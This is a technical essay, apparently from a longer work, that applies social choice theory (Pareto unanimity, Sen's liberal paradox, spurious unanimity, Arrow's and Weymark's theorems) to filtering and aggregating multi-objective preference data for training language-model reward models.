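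The core of the proof is geometric. With such even data, and for a θ of given length, each voter's share of the loss depends only on the angle between θ and v_i, and it falls as the angle narrows. Suppose θ gets some unanimous direction x wrong. Every voter's vector has a positive component along x, so tilting θ towards x by a suitable amount, without changing its length, narrows its angle with every v_i. That lowers every voter's share of the loss, so the original θ did not minimize the loss.

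The directions of real comparisons are much less even than this. In the four-response example, four of the six differences point towards more helpfulness and much less harmlessness. Equal length also matters. Hollender and Kraiczy found a case in which the directions are perfectly even but the lengths vary with direction, and Bradley-Terry training reverses a unanimous preference.

If the reward is linear, the developer can easily correct for length by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. In the example, this is enough to give both objectives positive weights, with helpfulness weighted nearly three times as heavily, and to move F above E. Evening out the directions takes more work and may require new comparisons.

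### Rules that enforce unanimity

Ge and colleagues adapt the Copeland rule from voting theory instead of minimising a loss. The rule scores each response by the number of others it beats by majority. A linear reward can't produce every ranking, so they fill the ranking from the top. They give first place to the response with the highest Copeland score among those that some θ can put first without reversing a unanimous pair, then fill the lower places in the same way. Checking whether such a θ exists means solving a linear program, which computers do efficiently, but with m responses the number of checks grows as m².

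The rule must explicitly ban reversing unanimous pairs, because Ge and colleagues proved that any linear rule that depends only on majorities violates unanimity on some set of votes. With this ban, the rule always produces a ranking if the voters are linear, since each voter's own ranking respects all the unanimous pairs.

Nasipuri and colleagues drop the assumption that voters are linear. They add a correction, or slack, to each response's linear reward. They then use one linear program to find the smallest total slack that makes the reward respect all unanimous pairs and the majority preferences that remain after they break any cycles. The slack exists only for responses in the dataset, so a developer can score new responses only with the linear reward, whose weights are θ. A second version of the program therefore also penalises θ for each comparison that it gets wrong without the slack.

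They tested this version on the Habermas Machine dataset, in which groups of five people rank four statements that a language model wrote on a topic for deliberation. Each trial used 500 questions, for a total of 2,000 statements with 768 features each. The table gives the share of preferences that θ alone reversed.

| Preferences | Bradley-Terry | Linear program |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
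| Majority but not unanimous | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

Nasipuri and colleagues report a 16.12% reduction in violations, which is the percentage-point difference in the last row. Nearly all of it comes from majority preferences, where a reversal doesn't violate the Pareto principle. The reduction on unanimous pairs is 1.8 points. These figures cover the comparisons used for fitting, so they don't show how either reward would rank new statements.

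The Bradley-Terry column is also the best available evidence on how much the theorem of Ge and colleagues matters in practice. Ordinary training on all comparisons reversed about one in 45 unanimous pairs. The voters were people rather than objectives, and the rate could easily differ on another dataset, but the failure occurs outside constructed examples.

### What filtering buys

Filtering removes the conflict pairs, whose disagreement keeps θ small. By definition, every objective prefers the winner of every unanimous pair, so if the objectives are linear in the features, setting θ equal to any one of the v_i orders all of these pairs correctly. Scaling up that θ widens every gap and brings the total loss arbitrarily close to zero. A θ that reverses even one pair has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.693, on that pair alone. An unconstrained fit that brings the total loss below log 2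 therefore orders every training pair correctly. Ge and colleagues use the same scaling argument for majority preferences that a linear reward can satisfy together.

The unanimity filter restores the Pareto principle on the training pairs, which training on all comparisons doesn't guarantee. In the four-response example, only E and F remain, and F ranks higher.

This depends on the objectives being linear in the features. If they aren't, a linear reward may not be able to satisfy all the unanimous pairs. The pairs still can't form a cycle, because each objective ranks the responses consistently. Nasipuri and colleagues give an example with three responses whose single feature is 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can only rise or fall along this line, so it can never rank the middle response first. They also state that a suitable θ exists if and only if no set of non-negative weights, not all zero,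 makes the weighted winner-minus-loser differences sum to zero. A developer can check this with a linear program before training.

The filter also discards the conflict pairs, which is unnecessary if the only aim is to respect unanimity. The rules of Ge and colleagues and of Nasipuri and colleagues treat the unanimous pairs as constraints and still use the majority preferences on conflict pairs.

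Even on filtered data, the guarantee can fail if something limits the size of the parameters. Hollender and Kraiczy show this with a single voter, so every comparison is unanimous. The voter has v = (0.5, 1), and the three responses are a = (1, 0), b = (0, 0) and c = (−0.1, 0.1). The voter gives them 0.5, 0 and 0.05, and so ranks a first, c second and b last. If θ must have length 1, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest near θ = (0.998, 0.055), which gives c a reward of about −0.09 and puts it below b. This happens because a wins two of the three comparisons, and in both it differs from the loser by a large amount, almost entirely in the first feature. The difference between c and b is small, and ranking c above b would mean turning θ by more than 40 degrees and narrowing the reward gaps in the other two pairs.

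With these numbers, the fit puts c above b only if θ can be longer than about 4.3. Weight decay (a common penalty on large parameters) or stopping training early can keep θ shorter than that. The first gradient step from θ = 0 points exactly along (1, 0), so stopping there would produce a reward model that ranks b above c, even though the only voter prefers c.

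## When agreement among objectives is misleading

A reward model that learns every unanimous preference may still learn some that the developer should reject. The unanimity rule treats the label on each kept pair as correct, but economists and philosophers have long known of cases in which everyone prefers x to y and the group still has no good reason to choose x.

### The liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that the weak Pareto principle conflicts with even a very small amount of individual liberty. His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would prefer that Prude read it because he would enjoy Prude's discomfort.

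| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | nobody reads | Prude reads | Lewd reads |
| Lewd | Prude reads | Lewd reads | nobody reads |

Suppose each man has the final say over his own reading. Then "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads" because Prude prefers it, and "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads" because Lewd prefers it. But both men prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so it ranks higher under weak Pareto. The ranking is circular, so every outcome has another one above it.

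The general theorem says that if a rule must handle all possible preferences and give at least two people the final say over one pair each, it cannot satisfy weak Pareto and always avoid cycles. For the proof, suppose person 1 has the final say over x and y, and person 2 over z and w. Person 1 ranks the four alternatives w, x, y, z, and person 2 ranks them y, z, w, x. Their rights therefore rank x above y and z above w. Both people prefer y to z and w to x, so weak Pareto adds those two rankings, which completes a cycle with x above y, y above z, z above w, and w above x. If the two pairs share one alternative, the book example gives the cycle. If they are the same pair, opposite preferences produce contradictory rankings.

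Sen concluded that the reasons behind a unanimous preference sometimes justify overriding it. Prude wants to keep Lewd from reading, and Lewd wants to see Prude shocked. Neither man's reason concerns his own reading, but the Pareto principle gives their preferences full weight regardless of the reasons.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard replied that people may trade their rights away. Prude could sign a contract to read the book on condition that Lewd doesn't, and both would be happier. The outcome is legitimate if they sign, but a planner isn't entitled to impose it just because they would prefer it. Robert Nozick, another philosopher, argued that people exercise their rights first, and that any social ranking, including Pareto, applies only to the choices that remain.

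Other critics objected to Sen's idea of liberty. Hillinger and Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general claim about choices that affect other people. Sen replied in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1971) that liberty would then protect an action only as long as nobody objected to it, and so would add nothing to the Pareto principle. Sugden argued in *Liberty, Preference, and Choice* (1985) that the theorem rests on a misleading account of liberty. Sen accepted part of this criticism in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), where he distinguished between getting what one would choose in private life and being in charge of the choice, and agreed that a theory of liberty needs both. He still saw a conflict between liberty and unanimity, and proposed letting each limit the other, guided by the trade-offs that the people concerned would endorse.

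If a developer uses different objectives to settle different pairs of responses, the results can form a cycle with a comparison that every objective endorses. Take a question about the dose of a medicine, with three responses: a detailed answer with warnings, the bare number, and a referral to a doctor. Harmlessness ranks them referral, detailed answer, bare number. Helpfulness ranks them detailed answer, bare number, referral. Suppose the developer uses the harmlessness ranking to choose between detailed answers and referrals, and the helpfulness ranking to choose between short answers and referrals, to prevent needless refusals. The referral then beats the detailed answer, the bare number beats the referral, and the detailed answer beats the bare number because both objectives rank it higher. No reward can fit all three comparisons. The unanimity filter avoids this problem because it keeps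 only the last comparison, but a developer who later adds rules for the conflict pairs can recreate the cycle.

### Agreement from opposite beliefs

Prude and Lewd know exactly what each outcome involves. When outcomes are uncertain, people can also agree because they disagree about the facts. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate this with a duel. Each gentleman assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to no duel and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A gentleman who expects to win with probability p gets an expected utility of

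p − 5(1 − p) = 6p − 5

from fighting, so he prefers to fight if p is above 5/6, or about 83%. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, both want the duel, and weak Pareto ranks it above no duel. But their chances can't add up to 180%. No single belief about the winner would make both men want to fight. With the average of their beliefs, each has an even chance, and the duel has an expected utility of −2 for both.

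The philosopher Philippe Mongin had named this problem "spurious unanimity" in a paper from 1997 that a journal published much later. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, shows how easily it arises. Let act a lead to outcome c if an event E happens and to c′ otherwise, and let act b do the reverse. For someone who gives E probability P and has utility function U, the advantage of a over b is

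(2P − 1) · (U(c) − U(c′)).

The product is positive whenever both factors have the same sign. One person can therefore prefer a because she thinks E is likely and c is good, while another prefers it because he thinks E is unlikely and c is bad.

Mongin argues against counting such agreement by considering an outside observer who must rank the options using only people's preferences and their reasons. A preference alone isn't a reason for the observer to share it. If people's reasons agree, the observer can adopt them, but if they conflict, the observer would need some further principle to choose between them. Spurious unanimity therefore gives the observer no reason either to accept the shared preference or to reject it. Gilboa and colleagues likewise deny only that the men's agreement justifies the duel.

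Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. In one example, everyone knows that a bridge will end a country's traditional way of life and make its poor more comfortable. One group wants the first effect and dislikes the second, while another group has the opposite preferences. Both support the bridge because each thinks the effect it wants outweighs the one it dislikes, but Mongin thinks their agreement shouldn't count.

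The two groups have opposed reasons, since each counts as a drawback what the other counts as a benefit. If merely different reasons made agreement spurious, this extension would cast doubt on almost every unanimous pair in a training set, because objectives differ in their reasons by design. But helpfulness and harmlessness aren't usually opposed in this way. A harmlessness score doesn't fall because an answer is useful, so both objectives can support the same response without contradicting each other.

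### Restricting the principle to shared beliefs

The full Pareto principle requires society to respect every unanimous preference. Mongin and others proved that if people's beliefs differ, a society that follows this principle and also maximises expected utility must, under mild conditions, adopt one person's beliefs or tastes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a related impossibility for a much broader class of preferences.

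Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler avoid this result by restricting the principle to options where everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, society must be indifferent too. They prove that this condition holds exactly when society's utility function is a weighted sum of individual utilities, as in an earlier theorem by John Harsanyi, and society's probabilities are a weighted sum of individual probabilities. The condition doesn't apply to the duel because the men disagree about who will win.

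*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) proposes a looser restriction, which accepts a unanimous preference if there is at least one belief that would still make everyone prefer the same option if they all held it. In the paper's example of a failure, two people bet on the price of oil because one thinks a high price has probability 2/3 and the other thinks 1/3. Both want to bet, but no shared belief would make both want to. An investment in a start-up passes, even though the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor at 30%, because the founder wants to share the risk and the deal would suit both of them at either probability. Applying the test requires knowing people's utilities but not their actual beliefs.

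Both restrictions leave more options unranked, which is a serious drawback for a rule that already ranks few. Shared beliefs can also be wrong. In a three-horse race adapted from an example in *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020), one person knows that horse 1 can't win, and another knows that horse 2 can't. Each gives the other two horses even chances, so both think a bet on horse 3 has a 50% chance of winning, the same as a bet that covers horses 1 and 2. The 2004 condition therefore makes society indifferent between the bets, even though the two people's combined knowledge implies that horse 3 will win.

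Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, call this problem "complementary ignorance", a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato. They point out that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle also knows enough to combine their information. Averaging the probabilities loses that information, since it still gives horse 3 only a 50% chance. They prefer to treat weighing people's interests as an ethical problem and pooling their beliefs as a separate, factual one.

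Mongin found an even stronger example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white, put it back, and see only their own draw. An observer asks them whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely to be even or odd. Someone who has drawn a white ball will say odd, because the other ball is probably not white. If both say odd, the observer can infer that both drew white, so the total is two, which is even, the opposite of what they agreed on. Both would change their answers if they heard each other's.

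### Contradictory readings of one prompt

A prompt can produce the same kind of agreement as the duel. Suppose a parent asks how to get into a son's phone. One response explains how to reset the phone, which erases its contents. The other explains how to read the contents from a computer backup. The parent may be helping a young child who has forgotten the passcode, or spying on an adult son.

| Reading of the prompt | Helpfulness prefers | Harmlessness prefers |
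|---|---|---|
| Child has forgotten the passcode | reset | backup |
| Parent is spying on an adult son | backup | reset |

A reset makes the phone usable again for the locked-out child but destroys photos. It is useless to the spying parent but protects the son's privacy. The two objectives therefore conflict on this pair under either reading. But if the helpfulness scorer scores the pair as if the user were a locked-out child, and the harmlessness scorer as if the user were a spying parent, both rate the reset higher and the filter keeps the pair as unanimous.

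The developer can adapt the shared-belief test by listing the plausible readings and scoring both objectives under each. If the four gaps in the example are equally large, no probability for the two readings makes both objectives favour the reset, so the pair fails. A stricter version requires the same winner under every reading, but it will discard many good pairs on ambiguous prompts. With two readings, both versions double the number of scores. Giving every scorer the same written interpretation of the prompt requires fewer scores and removes the contradiction, but if the interpretation is wrong, all the scorers will be wrong together.

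### Errors that scorers share

Agreement is most convincing when the judges are independent. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) discusses a decision maker who doubts a whole group of experts. A bet pays 1 in either of two good states and loses 2 in a bad one, so it is worth taking if the probability of the bad state is below one third. If every expert puts that probability at 20%, they all recommend the bet. But a decision maker who suspects that all of them are too optimistic might put it at 40% and refuse.

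Developers have reason to doubt model scorers too. *STAGE* gets its fifteen scores from one query to one language model, so any weakness in that model can affect every objective at once. Models that start from the same base model or learn from the same annotators can also share a bias toward long answers or a confident tone. Suppose response X is more helpful than Y by 2 points and less harmless by 1. If X is longer and each scorer adds 2 points for the extra length, X appears to win by 4 points on helpfulness and by 1 on harmlessness, so the objectives seem to agree when they actually conflict.

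A simple model shows what this does to a whole dataset. Let Tᵢ be the true gap between two responses on objective i, and let B be an error that all scorers share, which always favours the longer response. The scored gap is Tᵢ + B. Assume that B and the k true gaps are independent standard normal variables, so the error is as large as a typical true gap. Given B = b, each scored gap is positive with probability Φ(b), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and all k are positive with probability Φ(b)ᵏ. Since Φ(B) is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the average of this probability is

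∫₀¹ uᵏ du = 1/(k + 1).

The gaps are all positive with probability 1/(k + 1) and all negative with the same probability, so the filter keeps 2/(k + 1) of the pairs. The longer response wins in 1 − 2^(−(k+1)) of the kept pairs, which follows from integrating only from 1/2 to 1. A similar integral shows that the label is right on every objective in (k + 2)/2^(k+1) of the kept pairs.

| Objectives | Kept without the shared error | Kept with it | Kept pairs won by the longer response | Kept pairs right on every objective |
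|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 87.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% | 94% | 31% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 98% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 18% | 99.95% | 0.6% |

With ten objectives, the filter selects almost entirely for length, although length is unrelated to quality in this model. Adding objectives makes this worse because pairs with a large shared error are the most likely to pass the filter. If each scorer instead had an independent error of the same size, many labels would still be wrong, and with ten objectives only 5.6% of kept pairs would be labelled correctly on all ten, but the errors would not all favour the same kind of response. With the shared error, the longer response wins in every mislabelled pair, so training consistently teaches the model to write longer answers.

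Real scorers are probably better than this, and a smaller shared error has a weaker effect. But it is hard to tell how large the problem is from the survival rate, because real quality can produce the same pattern. If B were real quality that improved a response on every objective, the scored gaps would be the true gaps and every label would be right. In HelpSteer, most pairs survive even with five objectives. This may be because good answers really are better on everything, or because the annotators let a general impression influence every score.

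The SIPO experiment on BeaverTails offers some evidence that agreement among objectives can be misleading. Scores from a set of related models all indicated a gain in helpfulness, but separate scorers didn't confirm it.

### Checking the unanimous pairs

A developer can look for contradictory readings by having each scorer record, before scoring, how it interprets the user's request and which facts matter most. A person or another model can then flag unanimous pairs whose records contradict each other. For the phone question, the records would reveal the problem immediately. They are less useful when the scorers all favor longer answers, since a scorer may give a sensible reason for a preference that came from length.

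An independent judge is better suited to finding errors that the scorers share. The judge should be trained on different data from the scorers, and human experts are the safest choice for at least part of the sample. It should rescore each objective separately without seeing the original labels. If 300 randomly chosen unanimous pairs contain no mislabelled pair, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true mislabelling rate is below 1%, because a rate of 1% would produce a sample with no errors only about 5% of the time. This assumes the judge is right. If it disagrees with the scorers, someone still has to find out which of them made the mistake.

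To test for a suspected bias such as length, the developer can also add sentences that contain no new information to the losing response, then score it again. If its scores rise on several unrelated objectives, the scorers share a bias toward length. Counting how often the longer response wins can't establish this, because longer answers are sometimes better. The developer can then limit the difference in length between responses, as the Japanese LLM-jp-4 pipeline does with a factor of 1.5. This reduces the bias's influence but also removes pairs in which the extra length was useful.

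The urn example suggests letting scorers see each other's reasons and score again, since one may have noticed a fact that the others missed. But a persuasive mistake can spread the same way. The developer should therefore save the first scores before the scorers share reasons, and have the independent judge examine the pairs whose winner changes.

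## What the unanimity rule leaves unranked

Even if every label on the unanimous pairs is right, the conflict pairs remain unranked. In the example with responses A, B, C and D, half of all pairs are conflict pairs. One of them pairs A with B, the only two responses that no other response dominates, so the rule gives no guidance on the choice that matters most. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem explains why it is so hard to find a rule that keeps every unanimous preference and also ranks the conflict pairs without weighting the objectives.

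### Arrow's theorem

Arrow looked for a method that turns voters' rankings into a collective ranking and meets five conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of rankings.
2. The collective ranking is complete, so that it orders or ties every pair, and transitive. Transitivity means that if x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z.
3. It satisfies weak Pareto.
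4. The collective ranking of x and y depends only on how each voter ranks x and y (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
5. There is no dictator, a voter whose strict preferences always become the collective ones.

He proved that with three or more alternatives, no method meets all five.

Most of Arrow's conditions are as reasonable for objectives as for people. A developer applies one method to thousands of prompts, so almost any combination of rankings will come up. Arrow assumed a fixed set of alternatives, whereas each prompt has its own responses. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if there is no good method for voting even once, there is presumably none for voting repeatedly.

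The ban on dictators is easier to question. A developer may want to rank responses by harmlessness and use helpfulness only to break ties. Harmlessness is then a dictator in Arrow's sense, but the method meets his other four conditions. This can be sensible when the safety grade is coarse enough that responses to most everyday prompts tie. If the scores are real-valued, ties almost never occur, so helpfulness has practically no influence.

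The Borda count avoids a dictator but violates independence. With three points for first place, two for second and one for third, B gets 5 points and A gets 4. If D's harmlessness score fell from 5 to 1, A would move up a place on harmlessness and tie with B at 5 points, even though neither A's nor B's scores had changed.

Adding up scores has a different drawback, which is that the result depends on how each objective's scores are scaled. Doubling all the harmlessness scores would turn A's lead of 12 to 11 into a lead of 17 to 15 for B. Weymark (1984), in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings*, cites a proof by Amartya Sen that the theorem still holds when voters submit scores, as long as each voter's scale has an arbitrary zero and unit. Independence allows the method to use only two scores from each voter when ranking two responses, and on an arbitrary scale the gap between them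 shows only which is higher. To use the size of the gap, the developer has to set weights by deciding how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth.

### A ranking with gaps

The unanimity rule gives up completeness. Others have relaxed Arrow's second condition in different ways, while keeping the first, third and fourth:

| Requirement for the collective ranking | Who decides | If they disagree on a pair |
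|---|---|---|
| Complete and transitive | one voter | (not possible) |
| Transitive | one group | unranked |
| Complete, with transitive strict preferences | one group | tied |
| Transitive strict preferences only | one group | tied or unranked |

Weymark proved that if a ranking may be incomplete but must be transitive, there is exactly one group of voters that forms what he calls an oligarchy. Whenever all its members strictly prefer x to y, x ranks above y, whatever anyone else prefers. Whenever two members have opposite strict preferences over a pair, the pair stays unranked.

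The proof first shows that a group that can decide one pair against everyone else's opposition can decide every pair. Suppose a group gets x ranked above y when all its members prefer x and everyone else prefers y. Take two other alternatives, a and b. Let the group's members rank the four in the order a, x, y, b, and let everyone else rank a above x, y above x, and y above b. Weak Pareto puts a above x and y above b. The group puts x above y, so a ranks above b by transitivity. The outsiders could have ranked a and b either way, and by independence no other preferences matter for that pair. The group therefore gets a above b whenever its members agree on it. A similar argument covers pairs that include x or y, so the group is "decisive", meaning that it determines the ranking of any pair its members agree on.

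All voters together are decisive by weak Pareto, so if their number is finite, there is a smallest decisive group, G. Suppose that some members of G, the set S, prefer x to y, and that the remaining members, the set T, don't. Choose a third alternative w and consider these rankings:

- Members of S rank x first, w second and y third.
- Members of T rank both x and y above w.
- Everyone outside G ranks w above both x and y.

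Everyone in G prefers x to w, so x ranks above w. If y ranked at least as high as x, then y would also rank above w. But T prefers y to w and all other voters prefer w to y, so T would be decisive, which is impossible because T is smaller than G. So y can't rank at least as high as x. If a member of T prefers y to x, the same argument in reverse shows that x can't rank at least as high as y, so the pair is unranked.

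Arrow's theorem follows if the ranking must be complete. Two members of G could disagree and leave a pair unranked, so G must have a single member, who is a dictator.

If the method must treat all voters alike, the group G must contain every voter. Weymark then strengthens weak Pareto to require that the collective ranking follow ordinary dominance and tie any pair on which every voter is indifferent. The only method that meets all these conditions is the strong Pareto rule, which ranks x at least as high as y exactly when every voter does. A developer who filters by ordinary dominance applies this rule. Filtering by strict dominance meets every condition except the strengthened Pareto principle.

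A developer who wants to rank more pairs without weighting the objectives can therefore only shrink the group of objectives that must agree. With five independent objectives, cutting the group to two raises the share of ranked pairs from 6% to 50%, but the other three then have no influence on any pair that the two agree on. Weymark describes this as a trade-off between sharing power widely and making the ranking as complete as possible.

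### Calling every conflict a tie

Another option is to keep completeness but require transitivity only of strict preferences. The philosopher Frederic Schick had argued that rational indifference need not be transitive, so x can tie with y and y with z while x ranks above z. Gibbard proved in *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, written in 1969) that this also leads to an oligarchy. The only difference is that a disagreement among its members produces a tie.

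Gibbard called this system a "liberum veto" oligarchy, after the right of any member of the old Polish parliament to block a decision. *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness* (Duddy and Piggins, 2016) quotes him describing it as "a terrible way to govern a large group". A small oligarchy ignores everyone outside it, and a large one will rarely agree on anything. Filters with fifteen objectives have the second problem.

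Sen had already described the Pareto extension rule, the version in which everyone belongs to the oligarchy. The rule ranks one option above another when the first Pareto-dominates the second, and it treats every conflict pair as a tie. He proved that, when every combination of rankings is allowed, it is the only complete rule with transitive strict preferences that satisfies the strengthened Pareto principle, independence and equal treatment.

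In the running example, A conflicts with both B and D, so Sen's rule ties A with each of them. If A were as good as both, B and D would be equally good, but B dominates D. The same problem arises with D, which ties with both A and C although A dominates C.

These ties would affect training, because each one pulls the rewards of two responses together. The loss is the same as if the trainer had included each conflict pair with both labels. Fitting a free reward for each of the four responses to all six pairs gives rewards of 1.38 for B, 0.66 for A, −0.66 for D and −1.38 for C. The fitted model prefers B to A with probability 67%, A to D with 79% and D to C with 67%, although all three probabilities should be 50%.

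Sen's Pareto extension rule works better for choosing a response than for producing training labels. Weymark points out that if no voter has any ties, it leaves the same alternatives unbeaten as the strong Pareto rule, here A and B. The result also doesn't depend on how a developer splits up the search. For example, comparing A with D and B with C leaves A, B and D, and a final comparison removes D. Charles Plott showed that transitive strict preferences are enough for this kind of path independence when the ranking is complete.

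### Overruling a few objectives

A developer with many objectives may be willing to overrule one or two of them, but this could create a cycle in the ranking. *A Characterization of Consistent Collective Choice Rules* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2006) shows how much dissent a rule can overrule without ever producing a cycle.

Suppose there are n objectives, none of which ever ties two responses, and m responses to a prompt. Each objective ranks the responses consistently, so it must oppose at least one step of any cycle. A cycle therefore contains at least n oppositions. If the rule ranks a pair only when at most ℓ objectives oppose it, a cycle of up to m steps contains at most mℓ oppositions. No cycle is possible if

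n > mℓ.

With four responses and fifteen objectives, the rule can overrule up to three objectives. If the objectives are independent, this keeps 3.5% of pairs, compared with 0.006% under full unanimity. With ten responses and the same fifteen objectives, it can overrule only one. When there are at least as many responses as objectives, it can't overrule any, and Bossert and Suzumura prove that only the strong Pareto rule is left. This applies to Reward Consistency Sampling, which uses ten responses and at most four objectives.

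The resulting ranking isn't always transitive. In one example, x beats y and y beats z by three votes to one, but x and z split the votes evenly and stay unranked. This doesn't harm training as long as there are no cycles, because some complete ranking then agrees with every kept pair. A more serious drawback is that the rule gives every objective equal weight. If fourteen of the fifteen objectives concern style and accuracy, they can outvote harmlessness.

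Duddy and Piggins suggest using degrees of preference instead of leaving pairs unranked. Under their proportional rule, the degree to which x ranks above y is the share of voters who prefer it, so one dissenter out of a hundred only lowers the degree from 1 to 0.99. Each voter therefore has only a weak veto. The degrees still satisfy a loose form of transitivity, since if two thirds of voters prefer x to y and two thirds prefer y to z, at least one third must prefer x to z. If both shares are only one half, the guaranteed share falls to zero. Duddy and Piggins prove that if positive degrees for x over y and y over z must always give a positive degree for x over z, every member of the oligarchy regains a full veto. The proportional rule adds little when there are only two objectives, because every pair they disagree on gets a degree of one half in both directions.

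### One score or several

A score u represents a ranking if x ranks at least as high as y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y). For any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other, so every ranking that a score represents is complete. It is also transitive. The unanimity rule's ranking isn't complete and Sen's isn't transitive, so no score represents either of them. Reward models and the rewards implied by DPO models are scores, so they can't represent these rankings.

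A developer might try to get around this by treating small gaps in reward as unranked. For A, B, C and D, this works. If the rewards are B 2, A 1.2, D 0.5 and C 0, exactly the three unanimous pairs have gaps larger than 1. But it fails for the following four responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 2 |
| Q | 8 | 1 |
| R | 2 | 9 |
| S | 1 | 8 |

P dominates Q, R dominates S, and the other four pairs conflict. Suppose r(P) − r(Q) and r(R) − r(S) are both larger than a threshold t. Adding them and rearranging gives

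[r(P) − r(S)] + [r(R) − r(Q)] > 2t.

At least one of the two gaps in brackets must be larger than t, so the score ranks a conflict pair. This can happen for any prompt that has better and worse versions of both a risky answer and a refusal.

A score can still preserve the unanimous rankings, as any weighted sum with positive weights does. But Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, stress that nobody can recover the original ranking from such a score. Likewise, a reward model's scores don't show which of the six comparisons in the running example the objectives agree on.

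Their solution is to use a set of utility functions instead of one. They study preferences over lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. (A language model that samples its responses is a lottery in this sense.) One lottery p is at least as good as another, q, exactly when

E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for every u in the set U,

where E_p(u) is the average of u under p. If the functions disagree, the pair is unranked. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had mentioned the idea of a many-dimensional utility in 1944 without developing it.

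Dubra and colleagues prove that such a set exists, even when preferences are incomplete, if the outcomes form a compact metric space (as any finite set does) and the preferences meet two conditions. The first is that mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion doesn't change their order. The second is that if each lottery in one convergent sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second.

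Different sets of objectives can give the same unanimity rule, because adding a weighted sum of the existing objectives doesn't change which comparisons the rule accepts. If helpfulness and harmlessness both favour x, so does every weighted sum of them. The rule therefore accepts a comparison only when all possible weightings agree on it, from helpfulness alone to harmlessness alone.

Few developers are that undecided about the weights. Suppose one is sure only that helpfulness deserves between 30% and 70% of the weight. In the running example, A beats D whenever helpfulness has more than 25%, and D beats C whenever it has less than 75%, so both pairs are now ranked. Only A and B remain unranked, because their order changes at about 43%. Cato and Fleurbaey (2023), in *Fair social quasi-orderings*, mention a similar use of the OECD's Better Life Index, which measures well-being on several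 dimensions and lets users choose the weights. Comparisons that hold for a whole set of weights give an incomplete ranking that doesn't depend on any one choice of weights.

### Objectives that reserve judgment

A single objective may leave two responses unranked. Helpfulness, for instance, could mean thoroughness or brevity, and a long answer may be better on one and worse on the other. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, allow for this by giving each voter a set of utility functions. They point out that the usual Pareto principle overlooks a kind of agreement. If one voter prefers x to y and another can't compare them, the two don't agree that x is better, but neither thinks that y is at least as good as x.

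Under their principle, Pareto*, the collective must then also deny that y is at least as good as x. It can rank x higher or reserve judgment. A related condition, Pareto Incomparability, requires the collective to leave x and y unranked when no voter can compare them.

Pareto* holds exactly when, however we pick one utility function from each voter's set, the collective's set contains a weighted sum of those functions, up to an added constant. The weights can't be negative or all zero. (The theorem assumes that there are two outcomes that all the functions rank the same way.) Conversely, the ordinary Pareto principle requires every function in the collective's set to be a weighted sum of some such pick. A collective with a single function can satisfy the ordinary principle, however undecided its members are. Pareto* prevents the collective from dropping a function that all its members share.

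A reward model scores every response with a single function, so it always ranks two responses or ties them. Either result violates Pareto Incomparability if every objective treats the two as incomparable. Neither that condition nor the unanimity rule determines how to rank responses A and B when helpfulness clearly favours A and harmlessness clearly favours B, because the objectives disagree and neither treats the pair as incomparable.

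Pareto* is still useful for building a dataset. If the developer lets scorers abstain when the gap is small or the standard is ambiguous, a pair with one vote for x and one abstention can enter the dataset only with x as the winner. This suits uncertainty about values better than uncertainty about facts, because scorers who each lack a different fact may all abstain, which is again the problem of complementary ignorance. Kurata and Nakamura report that in an earlier paper, where beliefs also differed, Pareto* had the same problem as ordinary Pareto and gave no positive result.

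### Choosing from a partial ranking

An incomplete ranking may still be rational. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory, and Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, also denies that rationality requires it.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, gives the fullest defence. His example is a man who can prevent only one of two terrorist attacks. One would destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Sen argues that even after the most careful thought, the man may be unable to say that preventing either attack is at least as good as preventing the other. He can still rank many other pairs, such as the loss of Nineveh against the loss of all of Syria.

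Sen distinguishes an optimal option, which is at least as good as every other, from a maximal one, which has no better alternative. A and B are both maximal in the running example, but neither is optimal. Sen thinks it is enough to choose a maximal option, so Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks because it couldn't tell which was better, should have eaten either one.

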